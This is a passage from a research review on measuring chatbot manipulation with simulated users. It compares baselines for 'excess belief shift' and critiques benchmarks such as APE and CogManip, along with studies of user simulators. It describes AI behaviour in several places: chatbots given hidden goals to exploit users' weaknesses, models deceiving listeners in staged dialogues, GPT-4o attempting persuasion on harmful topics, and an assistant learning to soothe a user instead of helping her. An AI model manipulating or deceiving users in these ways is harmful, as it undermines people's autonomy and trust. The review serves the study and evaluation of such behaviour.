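excess(c) = shift(c) − shift(c*) = b(c) − b(c*)

The starting belief cancels because the same user starts both conversations. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so each b should be an average over many runs. Asking the simulated user what it believes halfway through may change what it says next, so it is safer to ask a copy and let the original continue. The conversation counts as manipulative if the excess is larger than a threshold the developer chooses.

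No published definition of manipulation seems to use a simulated user in this way. These formulas adapt the definitions for recommender systems, replacing Mirror's unbiased ranking or Carroll and colleagues' natural preference shift with the baseline conversation.

In the app case, suppose the user rates the statement that paid tools work better than free ones at 40 before the conversation. If the chatbot gave its facts and then accepted that free exercises might be enough, the rating would rise to 46. After the conversation in which the chatbot pressures the user, the rating is 61. The belief shift is 21 points, and subtracting the baseline shift of 6 leaves an excess of 15. If the threshold is 10, the conversation counts as manipulative.

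Now suppose the simulated user also starts at 40 but reports 44 after the neutral facts and 49 after the pressure. Its excess is 5, so the conversation passes. The simulated user was off by only two points in the neutral conversation, so a developer who had tested it only on similar conversations would have thought it accurate. An error that is the same in both conversations doesn't change the excess. If the simulated user had been 12 points too low each time, reporting 34 and 49, the excess would still have been 15. The definition depends on how much more the simulated user moves under pressure than without it, so researchers need to check that difference against people.

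The comparison also works only if the two conversations differ in little except the pressure. An unconstrained role-player may ask about prices in one and about sleep in the other, and the excess then includes the effect of the change of subject. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) suggests a remedy. The study examined people playing a game with an AI coach and found that fully simulated participants conversed differently from real ones. It therefore altered single participant messages in real dialogues and reran the coach on both versions. A study of manipulation would alter the chatbot's message instead. The app conversation would stay the same until the user says that free exercises are probably enough. The chatbot would then reply with the line about the premium plan in one version and a neutral answer in the other, and the simulated user would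 state its belief after each. This keeps the simulated part short, but it would miss pressure that builds up over many turns.

The average excess can be small even when the effects on individual users are large. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) presents an economic model of a person who updates beliefs correctly but remembers evidence imperfectly, and a manipulator who tampers with what the person recalls in favour of one conclusion. The tampering sometimes backfires, because recalling nothing in favour of the conclusion now counts as evidence against it, and the person's belief falls below the 50% at which it would otherwise have stayed. In other cases the tampering raises the belief. The average belief doesn't change, because a person who reasons correctly allows for the tampering on average, but more people end up strongly convinced. Real people may not reason so well, but the same thing could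 happen in the app case. If the pressure raised half of all users from 46 to 76 but annoyed the other half, who dropped to 16, the average excess would be zero. A developer should therefore look at how the excess varies across users as well as at its mean.

### Which baseline?

There are at least three plausible baselines. One is the user's initial belief, so any change counts as excess. Another is the user's belief after a neutral conversation that presents the same evidence without pressure. The third is the belief the user would hold if they had all the relevant facts and time to reflect on them.

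Three invented cases show how they differ. In the first, an honest chatbot corrects a user who has misread the trial of the mental health app and thinks it proved paid apps better than free exercises. In the second, a chatbot shows a smoker graphic pictures of diseased lungs. In the third, adapted from an example in Carroll and colleagues' 2023 survey, someone who wants a traveller to stay at home tells true stories about recent plane crashes. After neutral conversations with the same evidence, the three beliefs would have been 47, 62 and 44, respectively. With full information and reflection, they would have been 42, 85 and 12.

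| Case and statement rated | Before | After | Excess over initial belief | Excess over neutral conversation | Excess over reflective belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: "Paid apps beat free exercises" | 70 | 45 | −25 | −2 | +3 |
| Smoking pictures: "I should quit this year" | 50 | 80 | +30 | +18 | −5 |
| Crash stories: "I should cancel my flight" | 10 | 50 | +40 | +6 | +38 |

Using the initial belief as the baseline, with a threshold of 10 points in either direction, flags all three cases, including the honest correction. A chatbot trained to avoid such shifts would learn not to correct people's mistakes, which is a form of the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe.

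When the neutral conversation is used, the correction does not count as manipulation, but the smoking pictures do. Some people would accept that result, but many would not. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) has the same problem with a definition in words. It counts a person as manipulated if, among other possibilities, their response to a language agent bypassed rational deliberation or came from a faulty mental state, whether or not the agent intended this. The paper acknowledges that this definition may be too broad because it includes images of the dangers of smoking.

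The crash stories show the opposite weakness. The neutral conversation lists the same crashes in flat language and, like the stories, leaves out the millions of flights that landed safely. Most of the effect comes from this selection of facts, so the excess is only 6 points. The app case has the same flaw, because the chatbot never mentioned that the trial compared the app with no treatment, and a baseline built from the same facts would leave that out too. If a full account of the trial would have left the user at 41 rather than 46, the true excess was 20. A neutral baseline should therefore include the facts a fair adviser would have mentioned, and someone has to decide which facts those are.

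The reflective belief probably gives the most intuitive answers in the table, but nobody can observe it. Researchers can give people more information and more time, but they can't tell when someone has reflected enough. A language model asked for the user's considered opinion may give its own instead. This baseline also ignores how the person came to the belief. If a chatbot made the smoker feel so guilty about their children that the rating rose to 85, the excess would be zero, although guilt-tripping is a standard example of manipulation. It is also unclear which influences the reflective user should be free of. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* notes that peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass reason.

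Measuring against the reflective baseline can also penalize a chatbot for doing nothing. If the chatbot had said nothing about the trial, the first user would have stayed at 70, 28 points above the reflective belief. One can fix this by measuring the user's distance from the reflective belief before and after the conversation, and counting only an increase against the chatbot. Silence then scores zero, and the honest correction counts as a 25-point improvement.

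The choice of baseline already affects results with real people. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read deliberately one-sided flip cards instead of talking to a chatbot. One measure was whether people who were neutral or already leaned the intended way moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale. In the finance task, where the cards gave analysts' arguments about two funds, 17% did so after the cards and 42% after talking to a chatbot with a covert goal. In the health task, where the cards were supplement reviews with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", 58% did so after the cards and 50% after the chatbot. The health chatbot had a negative effect relative to the cards, but this may be due more to the persuasiveness of the reviews than to the chatbot. For their simulated participants, Akbulut and colleagues also generated control dialogues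 in which the chatbot only had to help the participant reach a decision. These dialogues are closer to a neutral baseline, since manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of the chatbot's replies.

Even if a user model predicted every belief behind the table correctly, the three columns of excess would still differ. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request. Someone who could predict both reactions exactly would still have to decide which of them counts.

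The neutral conversation has a strong practical advantage over the reflective belief because researchers can test it on real people. They can randomly assign participants to the two conversations and check the simulated user's average excess against theirs. Its weakness is that it leaves out whatever the chatbot left out, but a reviewer can at least look for those omissions in the transcript.

### A definition of deception built on a simulated listener

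The published measure most similar to the excess shift is a measure of deception. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models talk to each other, one as a potential deceiver and the other as a naive listener. In their dialogues, a seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist urged a patient to live more healthily, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two negotiators divided up some items. They represented the relevant state of the world as a list of facts, each true or false, and used a separate language model to infer what the listener believed about each fact from the dialogue and the listener's private information.

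Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the listener's distance from the truth over the conversation, divided by the number of messages n that the deceiver sent:

misalignment = ( Σ |truth − belief after| − Σ |truth − belief before| ) / n

The sums run over the listed facts. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, so "the house is spacious" and "the house has a garage" both have a truth value of 0. A buyer who knows nothing starts with a belief of 0.5 in each, so the total distance from the truth is 1.0. If four messages from the seller raise the beliefs to 0.9 and 0.6, the distance grows by 0.5 to 1.5, and the misalignment is 0.5 / 4, or 0.125. An honest correction gives a negative score. This measure is the before-and-after version of the reflective baseline, with the truth in place of the reflective belief.

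Abdulhai and colleagues compared the measure with four others, including "deceptive regret", which adds up every change in the listener's beliefs, regardless of direction. They criticise deceptive regret because it can't tell a correction from a deception, which is also why the initial belief fails as a baseline. The other three use a language model to judge the deceiver's messages without considering the listener. Of the four tasks, the charity dialogues scored lowest for falsehoods and highest for belief misalignment, which suggests that a listener can end up with wrong beliefs without hearing many false statements.

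Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with their ratings, 0.79, followed by deceptive regret at 0.74 and the three message-based measures at 0.58 to 0.67. With so few dialogues, the gap between the top two is too small to mean much. The raters took no part in the dialogues, and every listener was a language model, so the study doesn't show whether a person in the listener's place would have formed the beliefs the model generated for the listener.

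Belief misalignment would also miss most of the manipulation in the app conversation. The user might sign up because of the talk of lost progress and still have accurate beliefs about the price and the free trial. The missing control group would count only if someone had put it on the list of facts. The formal model of the listener is even narrower, because the listener assumes that whatever the deceiver says about a fact is very probably true and updates accordingly. Guilt and urgency play no part in that calculation, but a definition of manipulation needs a listener who can be influenced by things other than information.

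### What APE measures

Two benchmarks already put simulated users into conversations with chatbots that are trying to influence them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which covers 600 topics, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and mass murder. One language model, the persuader, is told to convince a user of a statement. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays the user, and its prompt sets its initial belief in the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100. The two usually talk for three rounds. After each round, a third model decides whether the persuader's latest message was an attempt to persuade, and a fourth identifies refusals.

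APE scores whether a model attempts persuasion, not how far the simulated user's belief moves. The software can ask for the belief after each turn, but Kowal and colleagues don't include this in their results. They argue that a failed attempt can still be dangerous, since the same message might work on someone more vulnerable. They also doubt that simulated users are as easy or as hard to persuade as people. Scoring attempts avoids this second problem and still gives useful results. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 extremely harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts.

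The researchers did validate the scoring of attempts, and the evaluator agreed with the majority vote of three human raters on 84% of messages. It was much worse at grading the strength of an attempt. On a scale with 100 levels, it did no better than chance and gave certain values, such as 85, far too often. Ratings may be similarly unreliable when a language model reads a conversation and scores its influence from 0 to 100.

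APE ignores the user's beliefs, but its results still depend somewhat on which model plays the user. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o in that role, the persuader's first-round refusals on the most harmful topics fell from 28% to 19%, and its persuasion attempts rose from 64% to 71%. Kowal and colleagues reasonably conclude that their main finding holds with either model, but they did not test which one elicits the behaviour that a real person would. APE also does not separate manipulation from persuasion. It counts any content apparently meant to shape someone's beliefs or actions as an attempt, including an honest argument for vaccination.

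### CogManip and its resistance index

CogManip comes closer to measuring an effect on the user. Yue and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, shopping, life planning, civic questions and unclear rules, and tested 13 models on all of them. The chatbot receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o plays the user for four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then reads the transcript, including the chatbot's private reasoning, and scores 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10.

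The same judge gives each conversation a Manipulation Resistance Index between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the simulated user stayed fully independent, and 0 means it gave in completely. The judge has to identify the user's stance, way of judging or emotional limits at the start and decide how far they have shifted by the end. It should lower the score only if the user's understanding, sense of risk or way of deciding has changed, not if the user's tone has merely softened.

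This amounts to using the initial belief as the baseline. If a user gave up a mistaken belief after hearing good evidence, their understanding would have changed, and a judge that followed the instructions closely could record this as low resistance. The index also tracks general changes in outlook rather than belief in a particular statement, so one can't subtract one conversation's belief from another's as in the app example.

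Yue and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.89 between the total manipulation score and the index, and conclude that stronger manipulation has more impact on the user. There are several reasons to discount this figure:

- One judge produces both scores in the same answer.
- The scoring guide builds in a link, because a strategy earns 9 or 10 points only if it leaves the user "completely deprived of autonomy".
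- The user's prompt tells it to waver when the chatbot targets its weaknesses.
- The correlation is across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. Each covers 200 conversations, and averaging of this kind hides the variation between individual conversations.

Human raters scored 1,680 of the conversations for manipulation. Their scores differed widely and, after standardisation, correlated with the judge's at 0.46. This comparison did not cover the index. Since no real person played the user in any conversation, the index shows how GPT-4o behaves when told to be vulnerable, as judged by GPT-4o. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack the "genuine irrationality" and complex resistance of real people.

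Another experiment in the paper has most of what is needed to measure excess shift. The researchers reran the scenarios with two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. In one version, they told the chatbot to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. In the other, they told it to push for a particular outcome, prolong the conversation or make the user more dependent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the index rose under the first instruction and fell under the second, while with GPT-5.4 it hardly changed. The objective version could serve as the baseline. If the simulated user also rated a specific statement before and after each version, the excess shift would be the difference between the two changes in rating. Researchers could then run the milder scenarios with people to see whether their ratings shift by the same amount.

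## Whether simulated users converse like real ones

A chatbot's messages depend on what the user writes, so a simulated user that behaves unlike a person will get different messages than a person would. In the app case, the pressure starts when the user says that free exercises are probably enough. A simulated user that agreed with everything would never see the line about the premium plan, and the developer would record a small excess shift. The simulation can also overstate the shift. If the teacher would have closed the window at the first mention of lost progress, but the simulated user stays for six more messages, the developer records the effect of pressure that the teacher would never have read.

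### Customer-service tests

Researchers can check a simulated user by giving people the same tasks. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model normally plays a customer who asks an AI agent to change a flight booking or handle a shop order. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, then ran 31 simulated users through the same tasks with the same agent. They compared the people and simulated users on style, the amount of information in each message, how they handled uncertainty, and how they reacted to errors.

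| Share of the user's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated users also volunteered more information. A person might ask for help with a return and wait for questions, while a simulated user often opened with a full name, email address and order number. When something went wrong, people complained or repeated themselves, while simulated users tended to redirect the agent politely. The underlying counts are rough because they come from matching words and cover all of a user's messages, not only those that followed an agent's mistake.

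Zhou and colleagues say simulated users create an "easy mode" for the agent, which completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. In a test of manipulation, the direction of the bias is less obvious, because a compliant user may be easier to sell to but also gives the chatbot less reason to apply pressure.

Asking a simulated user to behave more realistically did not make it more like people overall. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index. The best simulated user in the main study scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 against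 each other. The behavioural part of the index compares only averages, so a simulated user that was mildly polite in every conversation could match a population in which some people are effusive and others curt, even if a chatbot would pressure only the curt ones.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied how the errors vary between tasks and between people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and each person did four of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers ran the agent five times per task with a simulated customer and took three tasks from each possible success rate, from zero out of five to five out of five. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design. With US participants it was 45.2%, a seemingly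 small difference.

That average understates the errors because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Tasks that the agent never completed with the simulated customer succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that it completed three times out of five succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The calibration error, which averages the size of these gaps across the six difficulty levels and ignores their direction, was 15.1 percentage points. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, since an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it is able to complete. Chance is less likely to explain the shortfall on tasks of medium difficulty.

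The errors also differed between groups. With US speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time and the calibration error was 11.7. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time and the calibration error was 20.3. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 points, though the study included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. The calibration error was 18.9 for younger participants in India, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English. A developer who corrected a simulated user's average error for one group would therefore still have errors for another.

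Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A definition of manipulation based on bounded rationality needs a simulated user that makes such mistakes, because a manipulative chatbot can exploit them.

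### Objecting and leaving

In both studies, people played customers and had nothing of their own at stake. Records of ordinary chatbot use show what people do when the problem is their own, including when they give up. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine language models the first two messages of real conversations and had them either write the person's next message or end the conversation. The models continued between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, and all of them did worse than chance at predicting which people would stop.

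Those models are old, but newer work finds a similar problem in sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers, and the simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy. In the app case, a simulated teacher might keep considering an offer that the real one has already refused, giving the chatbot another chance to persuade with each extra round.

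Besides staying in conversations too long, simulated users may not object when real users would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and compares the person's next message with a simulated one. People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

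Huang's main measure is how much the pushback rate changes between endorsements and challenges. It does not penalize a simulated user for objecting slightly too often in both cases, just as an error that is equal in two conversations cancels out of the excess shift. By this measure, Luna fell 12 points short of people. Claude Opus 5.5 came closer, pushing back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, but it pushed back more than twice as often as people did. It might react to pressure by about the right amount and still steer the conversation differently from a real user.

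Luna's objections depended more on the facts than people's did. Luna disputed 48.8% of the challenges that a language-model judge considered wrong and 21.1% of those the judge considered right, while people disputed 23.8% and 19.3%. Luna sometimes contradicted the person it was playing. One user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna explained why it fails. A simulated user like this might catch a false claim about the app trial that the teacher would have believed, and a developer would then underestimate the harm. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the challenges were not assigned at random and language models did the labelling.

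Huang also showed Luna real users' replies to similar messages. Luna then objected at a rate closer to people's, but still about equally often after challenges and endorsements. Huang's explanation is that examples teach "how users talk, not when they push back".

### The range of real behaviour

A simulated population should also match the variety of real users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulated users pursue the same goals with an assistant. A language model described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests and gave feedback, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers then compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster, mainly using the Jensen–Shannon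 divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |

Even the best simulated users were much further from real users than real users were from each other. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its training data overlap with the test data. The researchers also combined pairs of simulated users by picking one of the two at random for each conversation. The gains were modest, and were largest when the two behaved differently. On coding, the best pair closed about a tenth of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the real-user level.

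A simulated population can omit some of real users' behavior and add behavior of its own. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out terse, businesslike users who give orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. A good score on coding also does not guarantee a good score on other measures. A simulated user trained with the HumanLM method matched the best models on coding, at 0.247, but scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index.

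Simulations seem to reproduce individual users even less well. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), real users varied from one occasion to the next only about 0.29 times as much as they differed from one another. For simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so they were much harder to tell apart. They were also too positive and lacked real users' negative emotions.

### Training simulated users to be more human

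Better prompts have had limited success in making simulated users converse like real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Several rewritten prompts changed summary statistics like this, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones. Other researchers have therefore changed how the model is trained or used a different kind of model.

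*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated customers on 8,040 real conversations between users of a mobile app and merchants' customer-service agents. Each simulated customer receives a profile with demographics, personality and initial intent. With each reply, it writes a reason and a score for its current intent. The customer "converts" by giving the merchant contact details.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate real customers' messages. In the second, it talks to a fixed assistant and earns a reward if its final intent score matches the real customer's, and a further reward if it got there by a similar route. To compare routes, the researchers line up the two sequences of scores, allowing one to move faster than the other, and add up the remaining differences, D. If the real customer took T turns and the simulated one T*, the reward for the route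 is

exp( −α (D + β|T* − T|) / T )

where α and β are constants. The researchers reduce it further if the simulated customer's intent barely changes.

In 3,866 test conversations, 50.5% of the customers simulated by the trained model converted, compared with 51.2% of the real ones. When general-purpose models played the same customers, conversion rates ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%. The trained model matched the individual customer's outcome 79.2% of the time, compared with at most 58.4% for models from outside the project. People who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked out the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

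That last result proves little by itself, because simulated customers can sound fairly human without making decisions like real customers. When the study's simulated customers had completed only the first stage of training, people picked out the real conversation 61.8% of the time, compared with over 98% for general-purpose models. But only 12.2% of these simulated customers converted.

The evidence for the fully trained version is better, because its training rewarded agreement with how real conversations ended. However, its intent scores came from another language model that read the transcripts, not from the customers themselves. The assistant in the main test also followed a standard procedure, so the test provides little evidence of how customers would respond to more or less pressure. Chen and colleagues partly checked this with seven assistants, whose ranking by conversion rate was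 nearly the same with simulated customers as with people playing customers (a rank correlation of 0.955). This suggests that simulated customers can put assistants in roughly the right order, but measuring an excess shift also requires the size of the difference to be right.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, made sounding human the goal of training. Their simulated user is a small language model that reads a person's earlier conversations, a persona summarised from them, and the current conversation. A larger model compares its reply with the person's real one and gives a score s from 1, if the real reply looks more like the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

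(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

Scores above 5 earn no extra reward, because in early experiments the simulated user learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than real ones. In a test with 360 people, participants mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit, up from 49% and 41% before training with this reward.

This is weak evidence about influence. One version of the simulated user scored only 4.7% for matching the content of what people had written in chat. A low score is understandable, since a person could say many things at any point in a conversation. But if the chatbot offers the teacher a free trial, a plausible acceptance and a plausible refusal could earn the same reward, and the definition depends on which one the teacher would give.

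Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, blame the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A base model, which has had none of this training, has learned to continue text by a great many authors. They describe it as a mixture of speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next message, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. In effect, the model picks a speaker who fits the conversation and generates the message that speaker would write. Assistant training narrows this mixture of speakers towards a single one.

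Their approach needs no further training. The base model reads the conversation and continues it. In a "tandem" version, it writes several candidate messages and an assistant model chooses one without editing it. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 on a measure of similarity to human text, well above their assistant versions. The researchers also compared sequences of three conversational moves, such as requesting and informing. The tandem's divergence from people was 0.280, compared with 0.331 for the base model Qwen3-14B and 0.389 for its further-trained version. In one travel-planning dialogue, the assistant opened by asking how the user was. The person and the base model both said they were fine, while the assistant-trained model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

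Kang and colleagues also criticise tests that ask people to spot the human. A simulated user can beat real people in these tests by always giving the most typical reply, although real people's replies vary. A base model keeps more of that variety, but this is a problem for the excess shift, which compares the same user in two conversations. Unless the prompt specifies who is speaking, the model may continue the neutral conversation as one person and the pressured one as another. Samples of a particular person's dialogue can help. The experiments by Kang and colleagues measure resemblance to human conversation, not whether a simulated user changes its mind when a real person would. They also warn that people often fail to do what they say they will, so a simulated user's promise to sign up is a poor predictor of a sale.

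### Rare and vulnerable users

A definition meant to protect vulnerable users can fail if the simulation leaves out a few unusual people. Suppose a chatbot's pressure produces an excess shift of 2 points in 95% of users and 40 points in the other 5%. A developer who looked at individual users, and not only at the average of 3.9, would find the problem. If the simulated population lacks the 5%, every user's excess shift is 2 points, so the developer would miss the problem even by looking at individuals. Leaving out the same number of typical users would change almost nothing. Omitting the unusual users is more dangerous when the definition is used as a manipulation penalty, because a chatbot can learn to target the few people on whom manipulation works.

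A small sample of simulated users can miss vulnerable users even if it is drawn from a perfectly representative population. If one user in 200 is vulnerable, a sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 600 simulated users.

Simulated users are not representative, so simply adding more of them may not help. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) used Mehri and colleagues' method to count how many clusters of real coding behaviour contained at least one simulated user. Users simulated by GPT-5.5 appeared in 63% of the clusters. Adding ready-made personas lowered coverage for four of the five models tested, including GPT-5.5, which fell to 59%. Extracting behaviours from real conversations, sampling them in realistic combinations and telling the model to act them out raised GPT-5.5's coverage to 78%. But one simulated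 user is enough for a cluster to count as covered, and people in the same cluster may differ in what sways them. For example, two users might write equally terse messages, but only one might panic at the mention of lost progress.

Researchers can also deliberately design simulated users to be vulnerable. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests chatbots with 30 simulated users in distress or with delusions, based on 40 documented cases. A clinically trained co-author checked that the users were plausible, but the paper cautions that simulated users cannot reproduce the full dynamics of real distress. *SimAI* (2026) simulates vulnerable users over long conversations and leaves open whether its safety findings carry over to real users. Tests like these can reveal whether a chatbot responds badly to messages a distressed person might send. They give much weaker evidence of what that person would believe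 afterwards, which is needed to calculate the excess shift.

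## Whether simulated users show human cognitive biases

In the app conversation, the chatbot relied on the teacher's tendency to accept defaults and dislike of losing progress. A simulated teacher without these biases would ignore the pressure, so the measured excess shift would be too small. If the simulated teacher's biases were stronger than the real teacher's, ordinary sales talk would count as manipulation.

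### Having a bias and portraying one

A language model can have a bias of its own. One example is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number someone has just seen, even a random one. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six small, old models for anchoring without asking them to play a person. The models were told that a roulette wheel had landed on 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' member countries are African. Variants used other questions and pairs of numbers. The experiment measured the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, and the higher number usually raised the average answer.

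To portray a bias, a model has to predict that a particular person would give in to a particular message. A model that isn't swayed by random numbers could in principle portray someone who is, but a model with a strong bias of its own might show that bias in every role, even when portraying a teacher who distrusts subscriptions. If the model makes the same choice without a description of the person in the prompt, the bias is probably its own.

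A simulated user's bias can also go in the same direction as the human bias and still be inaccurate. It may be too strong or too weak, or appear in simulations of the wrong people or in circumstances where real people don't show it. Most studies check the direction of the bias, fewer check its size, and very few check who shows it or under what circumstances.

### A test with 1,100 people

Pilli and Nallur (2026) ran the most direct test in conversation, reported in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*. They studied status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the current option, in 1,100 people who each made one of three decisions in a chat. The decisions came from a classic 1988 study: dividing a road-safety budget between cars and highways, choosing between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment, or choosing between teaching jobs at two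 colleges. For some participants, neither option was the current one. Others were told that one option was already in place, for example that they worked at College A and could stay or move to College B.

Before the decision, the chatbot held one of two conversations about an unrelated subject. In the simple one, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the participant liked pop music. In the complex one, it described a series of artists whose fees and number of shows depended on those of earlier artists, and told the participant to remember the last artist's details. The complex conversation was meant to create cognitive load, or mental effort, which might make people rely more on shortcuts.

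The table shows how often people chose one of the two options after the simple conversation.

| Option | When it was the status quo | When neither was | When the other was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget: 60% cars, 40% highways | 51% | 23% | 14% |
| Investment: moderate risk | 74% | 73% | 22% |
| Job: College A | 70% | 55% | 53% |

Pilli and Nallur then simulated each participant with OpenAI models from 2025. They gave the model the person's demographics and the transcript up to the decision, and had it make the choice. In a plain prompt, they told it only that it was a participant in a research study. In a second prompt, they asked it to answer as naturally as a human would in everyday life, and in a third, they told it to be highly susceptible to biases and to avoid overthinking.

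They measured the size of each bias with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, and the maximum is about 3.14. These are the effect sizes they report for people and for GPT-4.1:

| Decision and earlier conversation | People | Plain prompt | Natural prompt | Bias-prone prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, simple | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
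| Budget, complex | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 2.78 |
| Investment, simple | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| Investment, complex | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.76 |
| College job, simple | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |
| College job, complex | 0.58 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.63 |

Pilli and Nallur conclude that, at the group level, the models reproduced human biases "with precision". They mean that when GPT-4.1 showed a significant bias under the first two prompts, people did too. That gives a perfect score of 1.0, but the score doesn't measure how large the biases were. In the college decision, GPT-4.1's reported effect was about six times as large as people's. The bias-prone prompt produced a strong bias in every decision, including the investment decision, where the researchers found none in people. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1, with 0 under the plain prompt and 0.5 under the natural one.

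The effect sizes need caution because they don't follow from the choices in the first table. The figure for the college job closely matches a comparison between the 70% who stayed at College A and the 47% who stayed at College B, which mostly shows that College A was more popular. A measure of status quo bias would compare the shares who chose College A in the two conditions, 70% and 53%, which gives an h of 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.83 for the budget and 1.09 for the investment, the decision that supposedly showed no bias. Either the paper's calculation or its labelling of the choices must be wrong. If the table is right, GPT-4.1 may have missed the strongest bias in the experiment.

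This also makes the models' scores ambiguous. An h near 2.8 could mean that GPT-4.1 always kept its current job, or that it always picked the same college whatever its current job was. Neither pattern matches the choices of the people in the study, who were divided in every condition.

The individual results are weaker. GPT-4.1's best precision in predicting what each participant chose was 0.685, and GPT-5's was 0.615. Precision is the share of predictions of a given choice that are right. Going by the printed counts, always guessing the more popular option in each condition would have been right about 70% of the time. When Pilli and Nallur replaced everything the participants had typed with random text, precision fell only slightly. The predictions therefore reflected what people in general would do and depended little on what the particular person had written.

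The transcripts contained little useful information. A person's answer about pop music is almost no help in predicting whether they would change jobs, and age, sex and country of residence didn't significantly predict people's choices either. A longer conversation about the teacher's sleep and past subscriptions would give a simulated user more relevant information. But the result shows that a simulation can be given someone's details and still not represent that person.

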